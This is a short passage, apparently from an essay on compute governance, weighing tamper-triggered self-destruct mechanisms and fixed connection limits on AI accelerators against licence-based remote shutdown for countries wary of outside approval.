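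Self-destruct also suits countries that refuse to let outsiders approve their daily use of computing power. They could accept a fixed rule, such as a maximum number of connected accelerators, protected by a local trigger that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Nobody could then shut down their accelerators by withholding a licence, but the rule couldn't be updated if it turned out to be wrong.
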